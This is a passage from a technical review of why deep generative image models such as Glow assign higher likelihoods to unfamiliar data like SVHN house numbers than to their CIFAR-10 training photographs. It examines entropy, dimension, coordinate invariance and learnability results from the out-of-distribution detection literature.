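Nalisnick and colleagues also report failures. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on the CelebA portraits, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked at almost the same value as those of held-out portraits. The CIFAR images were closer to the training average than the held-out portraits were, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and accept the portraits. The researchers saw the same near-perfect overlap with PixelCNN on NotMNIST, and concluded that likelihoods have a limitation "seemingly worse" than the one reported in 2018.

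This limitation depends on the model as well as the data. PixelCNN missed nearly all the NotMNIST batches, while the VAE detected 99% of them with only two images per batch. Both were trained on the same clothing images, which have only one true density, so a difference this large must come from the models or from the VAE's approximate likelihood.

### Whether images lie in a shell

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still presents the gap between the region of highest density and the typical set as an inherent limitation of the likelihood. The Gaussian example shows that such a gap can exist, but it is less clear that trained image models resemble a Gaussian whose samples concentrate in a thin shell.

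Wang and colleagues point out that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, while keeping the same concentration of samples. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. House numbers had an average advantage of 2,290 nats in the 2018 measurements, and a similar Glow had an AUROC of 0.064. If the log-likelihoods are approximately bell-shaped, these figures give a rough estimate of 1,500 nats for the standard deviation of the difference in log-likelihood between a random house number and a random photograph, compared with 50 nats in the Gaussian example with the same number of dimensions. The log-likelihoods of images are much more spread out than the shell picture suggests, which may be why the test needed more than two images to detect SVHN reliably.

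Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a more literal version of the shell test, measuring how far each image's latent point lay from the sphere of radius √*d*. For a Gaussian, this is equivalent to the typicality test. On the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught only 9%, 19% and 35% of SVHN batches at the three batch sizes. On the Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it caught no MNIST batches. They suggest that the latent points may not be Gaussian, and that the full likelihood includes useful information from the volume term.

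Their choice of entropy estimate is another sign that the models were not exact. The natural way to estimate a model's entropy is to average the negative log-likelihoods of its own samples, but the successful test used training images instead. When they used samples for the Glow trained on FashionMNIST, detection of NotMNIST at *M* = 25 fell from 100% to zero. If the model matched its training distribution, samples and training images would have the same average log-likelihood, and the choice would hardly matter. The successful test therefore checks whether a batch has likelihoods like those of the training data, not whether it lies in the model's own typical set.

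### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain inversions without relying on shells. They apply the KL formula behind maximum-likelihood training to the unfamiliar data. Rearranged, it gives the average log-likelihood of data from *Q* under a model *P*<sub>θ</sub>:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

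The same formula holds for the familiar data from *P*. Subtracting one result from the other gives the average advantage of the unfamiliar data:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]=\big[H(P)-H(Q)\big]-\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)\big]$$

Training reduces KL(*P*‖*P*<sub>θ</sub>) but leaves both entropies unchanged. For an exact model KL(*P*‖*P*<sub>θ</sub>) is zero, and an inversion on average requires

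$$H(P)-H(Q)>\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Spread-out data have a low density even under their own distribution, and concentrated data can have a high density under a distribution that is slightly wrong for them. An inversion, in which unfamiliar data get a higher density than familiar data, occurs when the unfamiliar data's greater concentration raises their density by more than the mismatch with the distribution lowers it.

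In the Gaussian example, the entropy gap is −*d* log 0.9 = 0.1054*d*, and the divergence is ½*d*(0.81 − 1 − log 0.81) = 0.0104*d*. Their difference is 0.095*d*, as before. In 3,072 dimensions, the entropy gap is 324 nats and the divergence is 32 nats, so the difference is 292 nats. A divergence of 32 nats makes *Q* easy to tell apart from *P*, but it offsets only about a tenth of the entropy gap.

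A few extreme values could cause an inversion on average even if most individual pairs are not inverted. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. If Δ is positive and the difference between the log-likelihoods of a random unfamiliar input and a random familiar one has variance *σ*², the AUROC is at most *σ*²/Δ². In the Gaussian example this bound is about 92/*d*, which is useless in ten dimensions but guarantees an AUROC of at most 0.03 in 3,072 dimensions.

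### Entropy and divergence for photographs

The 2018 scores give rough values for the terms of the identity. A model's average score on its own collection cannot be lower than the collection's entropy, and a good model's score is close to it. With each collection scored by its own Glow, photographs averaged 1.4 bits per value more than house numbers. That difference approximates the entropy gap, about 4,300 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model's score on house numbers was a third of a bit per value higher than the house-number model's, and this difference approximates the divergence term.

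For the exact density of photographs to remove the inversion on average, its divergence from house numbers would have to exceed about 4,300 bits per image. This holds automatically if the two distributions do not overlap. If *Q* produces images to which *P* gives zero density, log *p* is minus infinity there and KL(*Q*‖*P*) is infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that a perfect model would then give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Since nobody observes this, they accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. They did not measure how much each term contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

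Whether the supports overlap slightly or not at all makes a large difference. Suppose that one image in a billion from the true CIFAR-10 distribution were a draw from the SVHN distribution. Then *p*(*x*) would be at least 10⁻⁹ × *q*(*x*) everywhere, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) would be at most log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. With an entropy gap of 4,300 bits, the exact density would still favour house numbers by thousands of bits. No realistic training set could show whether such images occur that rarely or never. Zhang and colleagues assume that the supports do not overlap.

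The average is a poor guide when the supports of *P* and *Q* only partly overlap. If 1% of house numbers lay outside the support of *P*, the divergence would be infinite and the averages would no longer be inverted. The remaining 99% could still have higher densities than nearly every photograph, giving an AUROC of about 0.01. Infinite divergence therefore rules out an inversion of the averages, but not an inversion in most pairs unless most of *Q* lies outside the support of *P*.

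The identity also shows a weakness in the typicality test, which accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that very different data could have the same likelihoods because their entropy and divergence offset each other. This happens in the Gaussian example if *Q* keeps its standard deviation of 0.9 but its centre moves away from the origin by a squared distance of 0.19*d*, which is a distance of about 24 units in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance of *Q*'s samples from the origin is then 0.81*d* + 0.19*d* = *d*, the same as for *P*. The average advantage is zero, the AUROC is close to 0.5, and even an unlimited batch would pass the typicality test. But anyone who knew the direction of the shift could identify the source of almost any single sample, because the centres are 24 units apart and the samples vary by only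 about one unit along that line.

### Raising the entropy of house numbers

The identity suggests that if low entropy gives house numbers their likelihood advantage, adding random noise to them should remove it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA and added Gaussian noise only to the house-number images (SVHN). As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC rose steadily from well below 0.5, and it was close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. Lu and colleagues saw a reversal at a noise level of 0.0064, though that figure may not be a standard deviation.

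Kim and Yoon also prove a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of the familiar data minus that of the noisy data. The bound rises with the amount of noise, because adding independent noise raises entropy. The proof relies only on KL divergence being non-negative, so the bound holds even if the model has learned nothing specific about house numbers.

For the same reason, the experiment does not show whether the model is right about clean house numbers. As with the fainter noise that Lu and colleagues used, part of the drop would occur under any model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value. That is almost as high as the 2018 Glow's score for photographs, so noisy house numbers had to lose nearly all of their average advantage at about this noise level. The experiment confirms that entropy can determine the ranking,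 but the noise may also have increased the divergence, and the AUROC does not separate the two effects.

### What adding dimensions does

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, use the identity to study dimension directly. They focus mainly on tables of measurements, which usually have fewer columns than images have pixel values. Their theorems concern the margin, which is the average log-likelihood of the familiar data minus that of the unfamiliar data. This equals −Δ, so a negative margin is an inversion.

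All the theorems assume that the learned density converges to the true density of *P*, that *P*, *Q* and the model have the same support, and that KL(*Q*‖*P*) is finite. They also assume a technical condition that prevents rare, extreme errors in the log-density from dominating the averages. The theorems differ in their other assumptions and in their conclusions.

| Further assumptions | What decreases linearly with *d* |
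|---|---|
| *P*'s coordinates are independent and all follow *p*; *Q*'s coordinates all follow *q*, with any dependence between them; *H*(*p*) − *H*(*q*) > KL(*q*‖*p*) | The margin itself |
| *P*'s coordinates are independent but may differ; *H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*) > KL(*Q*‖*P*) | A lower bound on the margin |
| *P*'s coordinates are independent, and each one meets the entropy condition separately | Both a lower and an upper bound |
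| *P* consists of independent blocks, with any dependence inside a block; *H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*) > KL(*Q*‖*P*) | A lower bound, with an exception for some ways of adding dimensions |

The Gaussian example meets the assumptions of the first row, so its margin is exactly −0.095*d*. The second row is much weaker because it gives a lower bound, which can fall while the margin stays the same. Suppose *Q* has a standard deviation of 0.9 in one coordinate and matches *P* in all the others. The margin is then −0.095 nats in any number of dimensions. The theorem's lower bound multiplies the worst entropy difference for a single coordinate by *d*, so in 3,072 dimensions it is −324 nats, which is correct but uninformative. Extra dimensions weaken the inversion in this case because they add variation to the scores without changing the margin, so the AUROC moves towards 0.5.

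The third row excludes such cases by requiring every coordinate to contribute to the inversion. Kim and colleagues prove that the AUROC then falls towards zero if the contributions do not shrink as coordinates are added and the variation in the log-likelihoods grows slowly enough. With independent coordinates of bounded variance, their upper bound on the AUROC falls as 1/*d*, like the Chebyshev bound above. The fourth row allows correlations inside a block, but it again gives only a lower bound, and adding dimensions to the block with the worst entropy difference per dimension can dilute that difference. Photographs also have no obvious division into independent blocks.

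Every row also starts from an inversion. For an exact model, the condition for an inversion is *H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*) > KL(*Q*‖*P*). The theorems describe how an inversion can grow with dimension once the distributions meet this condition, but they don't explain why photographs and house numbers would meet it.

### Reducing the number of components

To test the effect of dimension on images, Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis, which represents each image as a list of values that are as statistically independent as possible. They kept between 30 and 1,024 of these components and trained RealNVP flows on them. The flows' coupling layers used fully connected networks instead of the convolutional networks usual for images.

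| Training data | OOD data | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Fewer components weaken the inversion in all three pairs, as Kim and colleagues predicted. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, cutting the components from 1,024 to 30 raises the AUROC only from 0.23 to 0.31. If every component contributed equally and independently, as in the Gaussian example, the AUROC would rise to about 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.41 for CIFAR-100, where the measured value was 0.35, and 0.42 for CelebA, where it was 0.47. The calculation is therefore roughly right for CelebA but badly wrong for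 CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where most of the inversion remains at 30 components.

Removing components also discards information, which could push any AUROC towards 0.5, and the scores in the lower half of the table do fall. Kim and colleagues also tried shrinking the raw images before training Glow on them. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.07 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.36 at 16 by 16. But shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and removes fine texture, so it changes the entropies as well as the number of dimensions. When they trained on SVHN and tested on CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.985 to 0.998 as the images shrank to 8 by 8, contrary to the expected pattern.

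These experiments also use learned densities, which can perform worse as dimension rises even where the exact density would work. Kim and colleagues trained flows on 10,000 samples from a Gaussian and tested them against another Gaussian with the same entropy but a different mean. With equal entropies, the exact margin is KL(*Q*‖*P*), which cannot be negative. Yet in some settings the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension rose into the thousands. Swapping the two means usually restored the AUROC to 1, and the failure did not occur when the networks used a different activation function (the nonlinear step between layers). They therefore do not attribute the failure to high dimension alone, and they did not see it in real data.

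Dimension cannot be the sole cause of the inversion on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The flow trained on SVHN also used 1,024 components, yet it ranked CIFAR-10 correctly in 99% of pairs. A flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, which has similar complexity, stayed close to chance (0.5) with 1,024 components and showed no clear inversion. More dimensions can make an existing difference in density decisive, but which dataset has the higher density depends on the entropies and the divergence.

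## Dependence on coordinates and on the choice of alternatives

The two parts of the entropy identity behave differently when the data are rewritten in new coordinates. Suppose an invertible map *f* rewrites every input. The KL divergence between two distributions stays the same, because both densities change by the same factor at each point and the factor cancels in their ratio. Entropy does change:

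$$H(f(X))=H(X)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|\right]$$

The entropy gap behind an inversion therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the images. Modest stretching can alter it, because changes in volume multiply across dimensions. In the 2018 measurements, house numbers had an average advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension over photographs. A map that stretched distances around house numbers by a factor of 2.1, and left distances around photographs unchanged, would cancel that advantage.

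Le Lan and Dinh build their case against density-based detection on this dependence, which exists in one dimension as well as in 3,072.

### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh start from classification. A bitmap and an encrypted copy of it hold the same information about the object in the picture, so a perfect classifier for one format can be turned into a perfect classifier for the other by encrypting or decrypting the file first. Similarly, the rule "outside the unit circle" is *x*² + *y*² > 1 in Cartesian coordinates and *r* > 1 in polar ones. The choice of format can matter a great deal when data are scarce, but its influence should disappear with unlimited data and an unlimited network. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, under those ideal conditions, an anomaly detector should likewise flag the same data after any continuous invertible change of representation.

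A density threshold violates this principle even for a Gaussian. We can describe each point in 3,072 dimensions by its distance *r* from the origin and a list of angles. In these coordinates, the density of the standard Gaussian *P* is its original density multiplied by *r*³⁰⁷¹ and by a factor that depends only on the angles. This new density is zero at the origin and, for fixed angles, peaks at *r* ≈ 55.4, in the middle of the shell where the samples fall.

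This change also removes the inversion from the earlier example, in which the unfamiliar distribution *Q* had a standard deviation of 0.9. In the new coordinates, the entropies of *P* and *Q* differ by 0.1 nats instead of 324, while the divergence is still 32 nats. *Q*'s average log-likelihood advantage of 292 nats becomes a disadvantage of about 32, and the AUROC rises from a few in a billion to about 0.7. Most of the remaining error comes from the angles, which vary from sample to sample but carry no information about which distribution a sample came from. Rescaling each angle so that its values spread evenly removes that variation and raises the AUROC to practically 1, still with the same samples and the same exact knowledge of *P*.

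### Giving each point any density

Mapping each value to its cumulative probability, the chance that a random sample falls below it, makes the density useless for every distribution on the line. For the adult heights used earlier, with mean 1.75 metres and standard deviation 0.07, this map stretches distances at each height by a factor equal to the density there, so the new density is 1 everywhere. The density and the stretch are both 5.7 at 1.75 metres and both 0.063 at 1.96 metres. After the mapping, a density threshold can't separate any height from another. The typicality test fails too, because every input's log-density equals the average and so every input passes. In several dimensions, the same method works one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's cumulative probability given the coordinates before it.

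Le Lan and Dinh's first proposition goes further. Let *p* be strictly positive on a convex region, and let *s* be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then an invertible map exists under which the density at each point equals *s*(*x*). The map leaves every coordinate alone except the last, which it replaces with

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

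The stretch at *x* is *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*), so dividing the old density *p*(*x*) by the stretch gives a new density of *s*(*x*). Choosing *s* = 1/*p* for the heights exactly reverses the ranking, so the new density is 0.18 at the average height and 15.8 at 1.96 metres. An adversary could instead make the density low for a group of ordinary inputs and high for everything else, including all the outliers.

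Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, as a normalizing flow does when it maps its data to a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. The second proposition shows that in two or more dimensions, for any inlier and any outlier, some continuous bijection exchanges their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's outputs are exactly Gaussian, that does not determine which inputs it maps near the Gaussian's centre. The construction first turns the distribution into a uniform one on a cube, then applies a linear map so that some ball inside the region contains both points and is centred midway between them. Next it rotates the ball by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre. The angle is half a turn at the distance of the two points, which swaps them, and falls to zero at the ball's surface. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform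 distribution stays uniform, and undoing the earlier steps restores the original distribution. Its entropy is also unchanged, so the exchange makes the typicality test fail as well.

### Black, white and grey pixels

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour coordinates. They draw 15,625 pixels from a mixture of three uniform distributions and arrange them in a square. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 10. A few are white, with values between 255 and 256, and even fewer are dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but the grey ones, which are hard to tell from the black, have the lowest density.

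The near-black colours fill a volume of 1,000 and the white ones a volume of 1, so white pixels can be a thousand times rarer and still have the same density. The paper prints the weight of white within the black-and-white part of the mixture as 1001⁻³. This cannot be right, because it would make white about a million times less dense than black, and the density threshold would then correctly flag the white pixels. A weight of 1/1001 gives the densities the paper states.

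| Colour | Volume | Probability with weight 1/1001 | Density with weight 1/1001 | Density with the printed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 1,000 | 99.89% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| White | 1 | 0.10% | 0.0010 | 0.000000001 |
| Dark grey | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With the corrected weight, about 16 of the 15,625 pixels should be white and one or two grey. The misprint does not affect the argument.

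### Are pixel coordinates good enough?

One objection is that researchers give flows pixel values, not scrambled images, and that this fixed format might happen to suit the task and so act as a helpful inductive bias. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely tamper with inputs on purpose, but they answer that pixel values are themselves the result of many transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to reproduce a reference card well, cameras process what they record, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank their pictures to an arbitrary size. Distance between pixel values also doesn't usually match similarity of content. Using a few meaningful features instead would not solve the problem, because one can stretch those axes too.

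Their answer shows that a density test on pixels relies on an assumption about anomalies that its users seldom state, but not that the assumption is false for any particular pair of datasets. The maps in the propositions exist for every distribution, but most of them do not resemble what a camera does.

Zhang and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot move a point into or out of the support, so if house numbers lie outside the support of the photographs, no change of coordinates can rank them above photographs. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, which they defend by pointing out that adding even the faintest Gaussian noise to the images would make it so. But a positive density can still be too small to matter. If the exact density of photographs were ten bits per dimension lower at house numbers than at photographs, a map would have to shrink distances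 around the house numbers about a thousandfold in every direction to make up the difference.

The propositions in their original form do not apply to discrete data. Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so there are finitely many of them, and a model such as PixelCNN gives each one a probability. Relabelling the images does not change those probabilities, since there is no volume to stretch. They do change with the decision about which inputs count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh mention the ways of splitting text into tokens, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and even the choice of language. In the coloured-pixel example, if each channel takes whole values, there are 1,000 near-black colours and one white, and with the corrected weight each of the 1,001 colours is equally probable. Together, the near-black pixels are a thousand times more common than white, but that comparison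 requires deciding that the 1,000 colours belong together.

The same difficulty arises with photographs. The probability of a picture of grass has to be divided among an immense number of variants that nobody could tell apart, whereas a picture of a plain wall has fewer such variants.

### The uniform background

Le Lan and Dinh suggest replacing the density with the ratio *q*/*p*, where *p* is the density of familiar data and *q* is the density of unfamiliar data. This ratio is the same in all coordinates. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging inputs with a large *q*/*p* also catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

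Järve and colleagues use this to prove that the likelihood is an optimal detector when unfamiliar data are uniform. If *q* is a constant *c*, the ratio is *c*/*p*, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest likelihood also ranks them from highest to lowest ratio. Their proof extends an argument Bishop made for a single threshold. The likelihood is also optimal whenever *q*/*p* depends only on *p* and falls as *p* rises, for example when *P* and *Q* are Gaussians with the same centre and *Q* is wider. When *Q* is narrower, *q*/*p* rises with *p*, and the best rule is to flag the inputs with the highest likelihood.

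The 2018 scores look less strange when read as a comparison with random pixels, meaning a uniform distribution in which every image of a given size is equally probable. Under that distribution, every image scores 8 bits per value, so subtracting a model's score from 8 gives the evidence, in bits per value, for the model's distribution against the uniform one.

| Images scored by the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Evidence against random pixels (bits per value) |
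|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 4.5 |
| SVHN house numbers | 5.6 |
| A constant image | 7.4 |
| Random pixels | −7.8 |

The likelihood rejects random pixels by a very large margin, which is the case where the theorem guarantees success. Images of house numbers look even less like random pixels than photographs do, so the same score accepts them.

Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the unfamiliar data uniform. Under Le Lan and Dinh's conditions, this is easy to show for any one *Q*. Applying the cumulative-probability map of *Q* instead of *P* makes *Q* uniform and changes the density of *P* to *p*/*q*. But building the map requires knowing *q*, and anyone who knew *q* could use the ratio directly. In practice, likelihood-ratio methods replace *q* with a guess, such as a model of images in general.

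Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to generative models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A user wants the probability that an input is OOD, which depends on *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), but a generative model estimates only *p*(*x*). In their example, the familiar data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and the unfamiliar data one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it is the same at −2 and 2. Moving the model's centre down to −3 is enough to raise the AUROC to 0.92, the highest any score can achieve, although the model then fits the familiar data terribly.

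Li and colleagues report a similar conflict in trained models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features that a classifier computes from ImageNet photographs, then made the fit worse by moving the covariance matrices towards the identity in steps. Detection improved at every step. They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on the CelebA portraits, and the flows with better likelihoods on held-out portraits were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that generative models are not a principled solution, and that *p*(*x*) in general gives no information about the ratio. The second claim is too strong for practical purposes. If the plausible alternatives do not also have a tiny density at *x*, then a very small *p*(*x*) implies a large ratio, which is why the likelihood can reject random pixels. The likelihood is unreliable against alternatives concentrated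 where *p* is moderate or high.

### Every score misses something

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails against some alternatives, even if the tester knows *P* exactly. Their Proposition 1 covers any test that bases its decision on a single number *φ*(*x*) computed from one input *x*. It assumes only that different inputs can have the same score, which excludes scores that encode the whole image in one number.

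The proof builds an alternative *Q* that the test cannot detect:

1. For a range of score values that has non-zero probability under *P*, take the inputs that share each value and pick out a subset *A* of them, neither all nor none by probability.
2. Let *Q* produce each score value exactly as often as *P* does, but make the inputs in *A* less common among those that share it. If *A* held half of the probability at some score, halving its weight and renormalising leaves it with a third.
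3. *Q* now differs from *P*, since it produces members of *A* less often.
4. The scores have the same distribution under both. Whatever scores the test rejects, it rejects samples of *Q* exactly as often as samples of *P*, so the AUROC is 0.5.

An alternative distribution can evade a likelihood test by rearranging probability among inputs of equal density. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian. One alternative reflects samples from two opposite quadrants into the other two, leaving half of the plane empty. Another moves each sample onto a diagonal line at its original distance from the origin. Both changes would be obvious in a plot, but every sample keeps its distance from the origin and therefore its density under the Gaussian. The typicality test cannot detect these changes either, because it uses only the input's log-density.

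Photographs turned upside down come close to being such an alternative for Glow, whose likelihoods barely distinguished them from upright ones.

The undetectable alternative *Q* depends on the score, so the proposition does not provide one *Q* that no test can detect. Someone with a particular *Q* in mind can usually find a score that detects it.

### Learning a detector from familiar data alone

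No real system knows *P* exactly. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what an algorithm can achieve from samples of the familiar data. They call detection learnable for a collection of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if one algorithm approaches the best available performance on every pair as the training set grows, with a single bound on its shortfall for all pairs. The algorithm may use any score, so the results are not specific to likelihoods.

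Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the collection contains all possible pairs, because familiar and unfamiliar data can then overlap. Without overlap, detection using fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The set of possible stored CIFAR-10 images is finite, but it has 256³⁰⁷² members, and a guarantee about ever larger training sets has little bearing on a training set of 50,000 photographs. Fang and colleagues also give positive results for narrower collections, including cases where unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

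Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of familiar samples the algorithm needs depend on the distribution. Even then, separate supports are not enough for learnability. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, so an algorithm that accepts much beyond the samples risks accepting unfamiliar data, while one that accepts little beyond them will reject familiar data. The proof also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper. If a tenth of the test inputs are unfamiliar, every algorithm has an error rate of at least 9% in some case, compared with 10% for accepting every input.

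Adding a further assumption changes the answer:

| Assumptions about the distributions | Learnable if the number of samples may depend on the distribution | Learnable with one bound on the number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
| Separate supports, and a limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
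| Separate supports, with the familiar one convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a familiar distribution that has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

When there is a minimum distance, the algorithm accepts everything within that distance of a training example. When the familiar density cannot change abruptly, it estimates that density and accepts regions where the estimate is high enough. This second algorithm is Bishop's rule, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it works in any number of dimensions. Pixel values are bounded, so images meet the condition on size. The impossibility theorems therefore do not show that density thresholds must fail in high dimensions. However, the positive theorems leave open whether a realistic number of photographs would be enough, and nobody has established that the distribution of photographs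 is smooth in the required sense.

### The inversion on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

None of these theorems implies that a model trained on photographs will assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. Proposition 1 produces alternatives with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whereas Glow's AUROC for photographs against house numbers was 0.064. Glow's likelihoods separate the two collections well, though in the wrong order, so this pair is not one of the undetectable ones.

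Le Lan and Dinh's propositions would still hold if Glow had ranked every SVHN house number below every photograph, so they don't explain the ranking it actually gave. They also apply whichever dataset a model is trained on, yet a model trained on SVHN gives photographs the lower likelihood in the same pixel coordinates. Coordinates also can't explain why three VAEs trained on the same clothing images gave such different results against MNIST.

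The comparison with random pixels comes closest to an explanation because it identifies the kind of alternative the likelihood suits, and house numbers are a different kind. But the evidence in that comparison came from a trained Glow model. No choice of coordinates or background can settle whether the exact density of photographs would also give house numbers 5.6 bits per value or practically none, because that depends on the true distribution.

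## Whether the learned density is simply wrong

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to estimation error because they hold that photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, or a handwritten digit from the FashionMNIST distribution, even with infinitely many draws. If so, the true density of photographs is zero at every house number, and it would rank every photograph above every house number, giving an AUROC of 1.

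Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption. They defend it partly by describing what would follow if the supports overlapped, as the typical-set explanation requires.

### If the supports overlapped

If samples of the unfamiliar distribution *Q* sometimes fall in the support of the familiar distribution *P*, every test has a non-zero probability of error (their Proposition 2). This is a weak objection to overlap, because the error can be negligible. The two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 have the same support, yet in 3,072 dimensions the best test gets only a few pairs in a billion wrong.

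The proposition also needs an extra condition. Zhang and colleagues moved the samples of a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line. The line lies inside the Gaussian's support, but a Gaussian sample lands exactly on it with probability zero. A test that flags points on the line therefore makes no errors, even though the supports overlap.

A wrong model could also detect unfamiliar data better than the exact one. A model with density proportional to *p*/*q*, where that is possible, ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, which no other score can beat. To show this with images, Zhang and colleagues needed a distribution with a known density, so they used a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the "true" distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a second Glow on them for 50 epochs, and tested both models on the CelebA portraits.

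| Model | Bits per dimension on images from the "true" distribution | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The published Glow, exact by construction | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| The second Glow, partially trained | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The second model gave lower likelihoods to both collections, but it lowered those of the portraits more, so the two collections were further apart. The improvement is small and comes from one OOD collection. Zhang and colleagues regard this conflict between fit and detection as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap, but it is not absurd. It can arise whenever the density ranks inputs differently from the ratio, and Li and colleagues also found it with a model of real photographs' features.

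Their third objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For example, if a list has 100 independent binary values, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable list is all ones. It is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular list with 75 ones. Yet the typical set leaves it out, because nearly all samples have close to 75 ones. Replacing one list in the typical set that has 75 ones with the list of all ones gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot explain why a detector should reject the list of all ones and accept the list it replaced.

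This objection is sound, but it shows only that a user of the typicality test needs some reason to expect out-of-distribution data in regions of unusually high density, not that the supports are disjoint. Zhang and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. If models are known to assign simple images likelihoods that are too high, a test that rejects images with unusually high likelihoods will correct for that error, whatever the true density is. The test's successes are therefore compatible with the view that the learned density is wrong.

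### How little error an inversion needs

Zhang and colleagues use a finite example to explain how a model could be so wrong about house numbers while generating passable photographs and scoring well on held-out ones. The familiar distribution gives equal probability to each of a million items. A model moves a little probability from each of them to a much smaller set of unfamiliar items, until each unfamiliar item is slightly more probable than each familiar one. The loss in the table is the average negative log-likelihood of familiar items.

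| Number of unfamiliar items | Probability moved to them | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 0 | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

The error harms the model's fit less when the unfamiliar set occupies a smaller volume. Zhang and colleagues think that images of house numbers may occupy a much smaller volume than photographs, because far more combinations of pixels produce a textured image than a smooth one. At the extremes, the first pixel of a single-colour image determines all the others, whereas the pixels of random noise can take any values.

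At the scale of real images the cost almost vanishes. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Start with a perfect model *p*\* of CIFAR-10 and mix in one part in a million of a density *q* that models house numbers well:

$$p_\theta(x)=(1-10^{-6})\,p^*(x)+10^{-6}\,q(x)$$

The loss on test photographs rises by at most −log(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about a millionth of a nat. At a house number *x*, the density is at least 10⁻⁶ *q*(*x*), where *q* is a dedicated model of house numbers, so the log-likelihood is at most log 10⁶ = 13.8 nats below that of *q*. A reduction of 13.8 nats would barely affect the average advantage of about 2,290 nats that house numbers had over photographs in the 2018 measurements.

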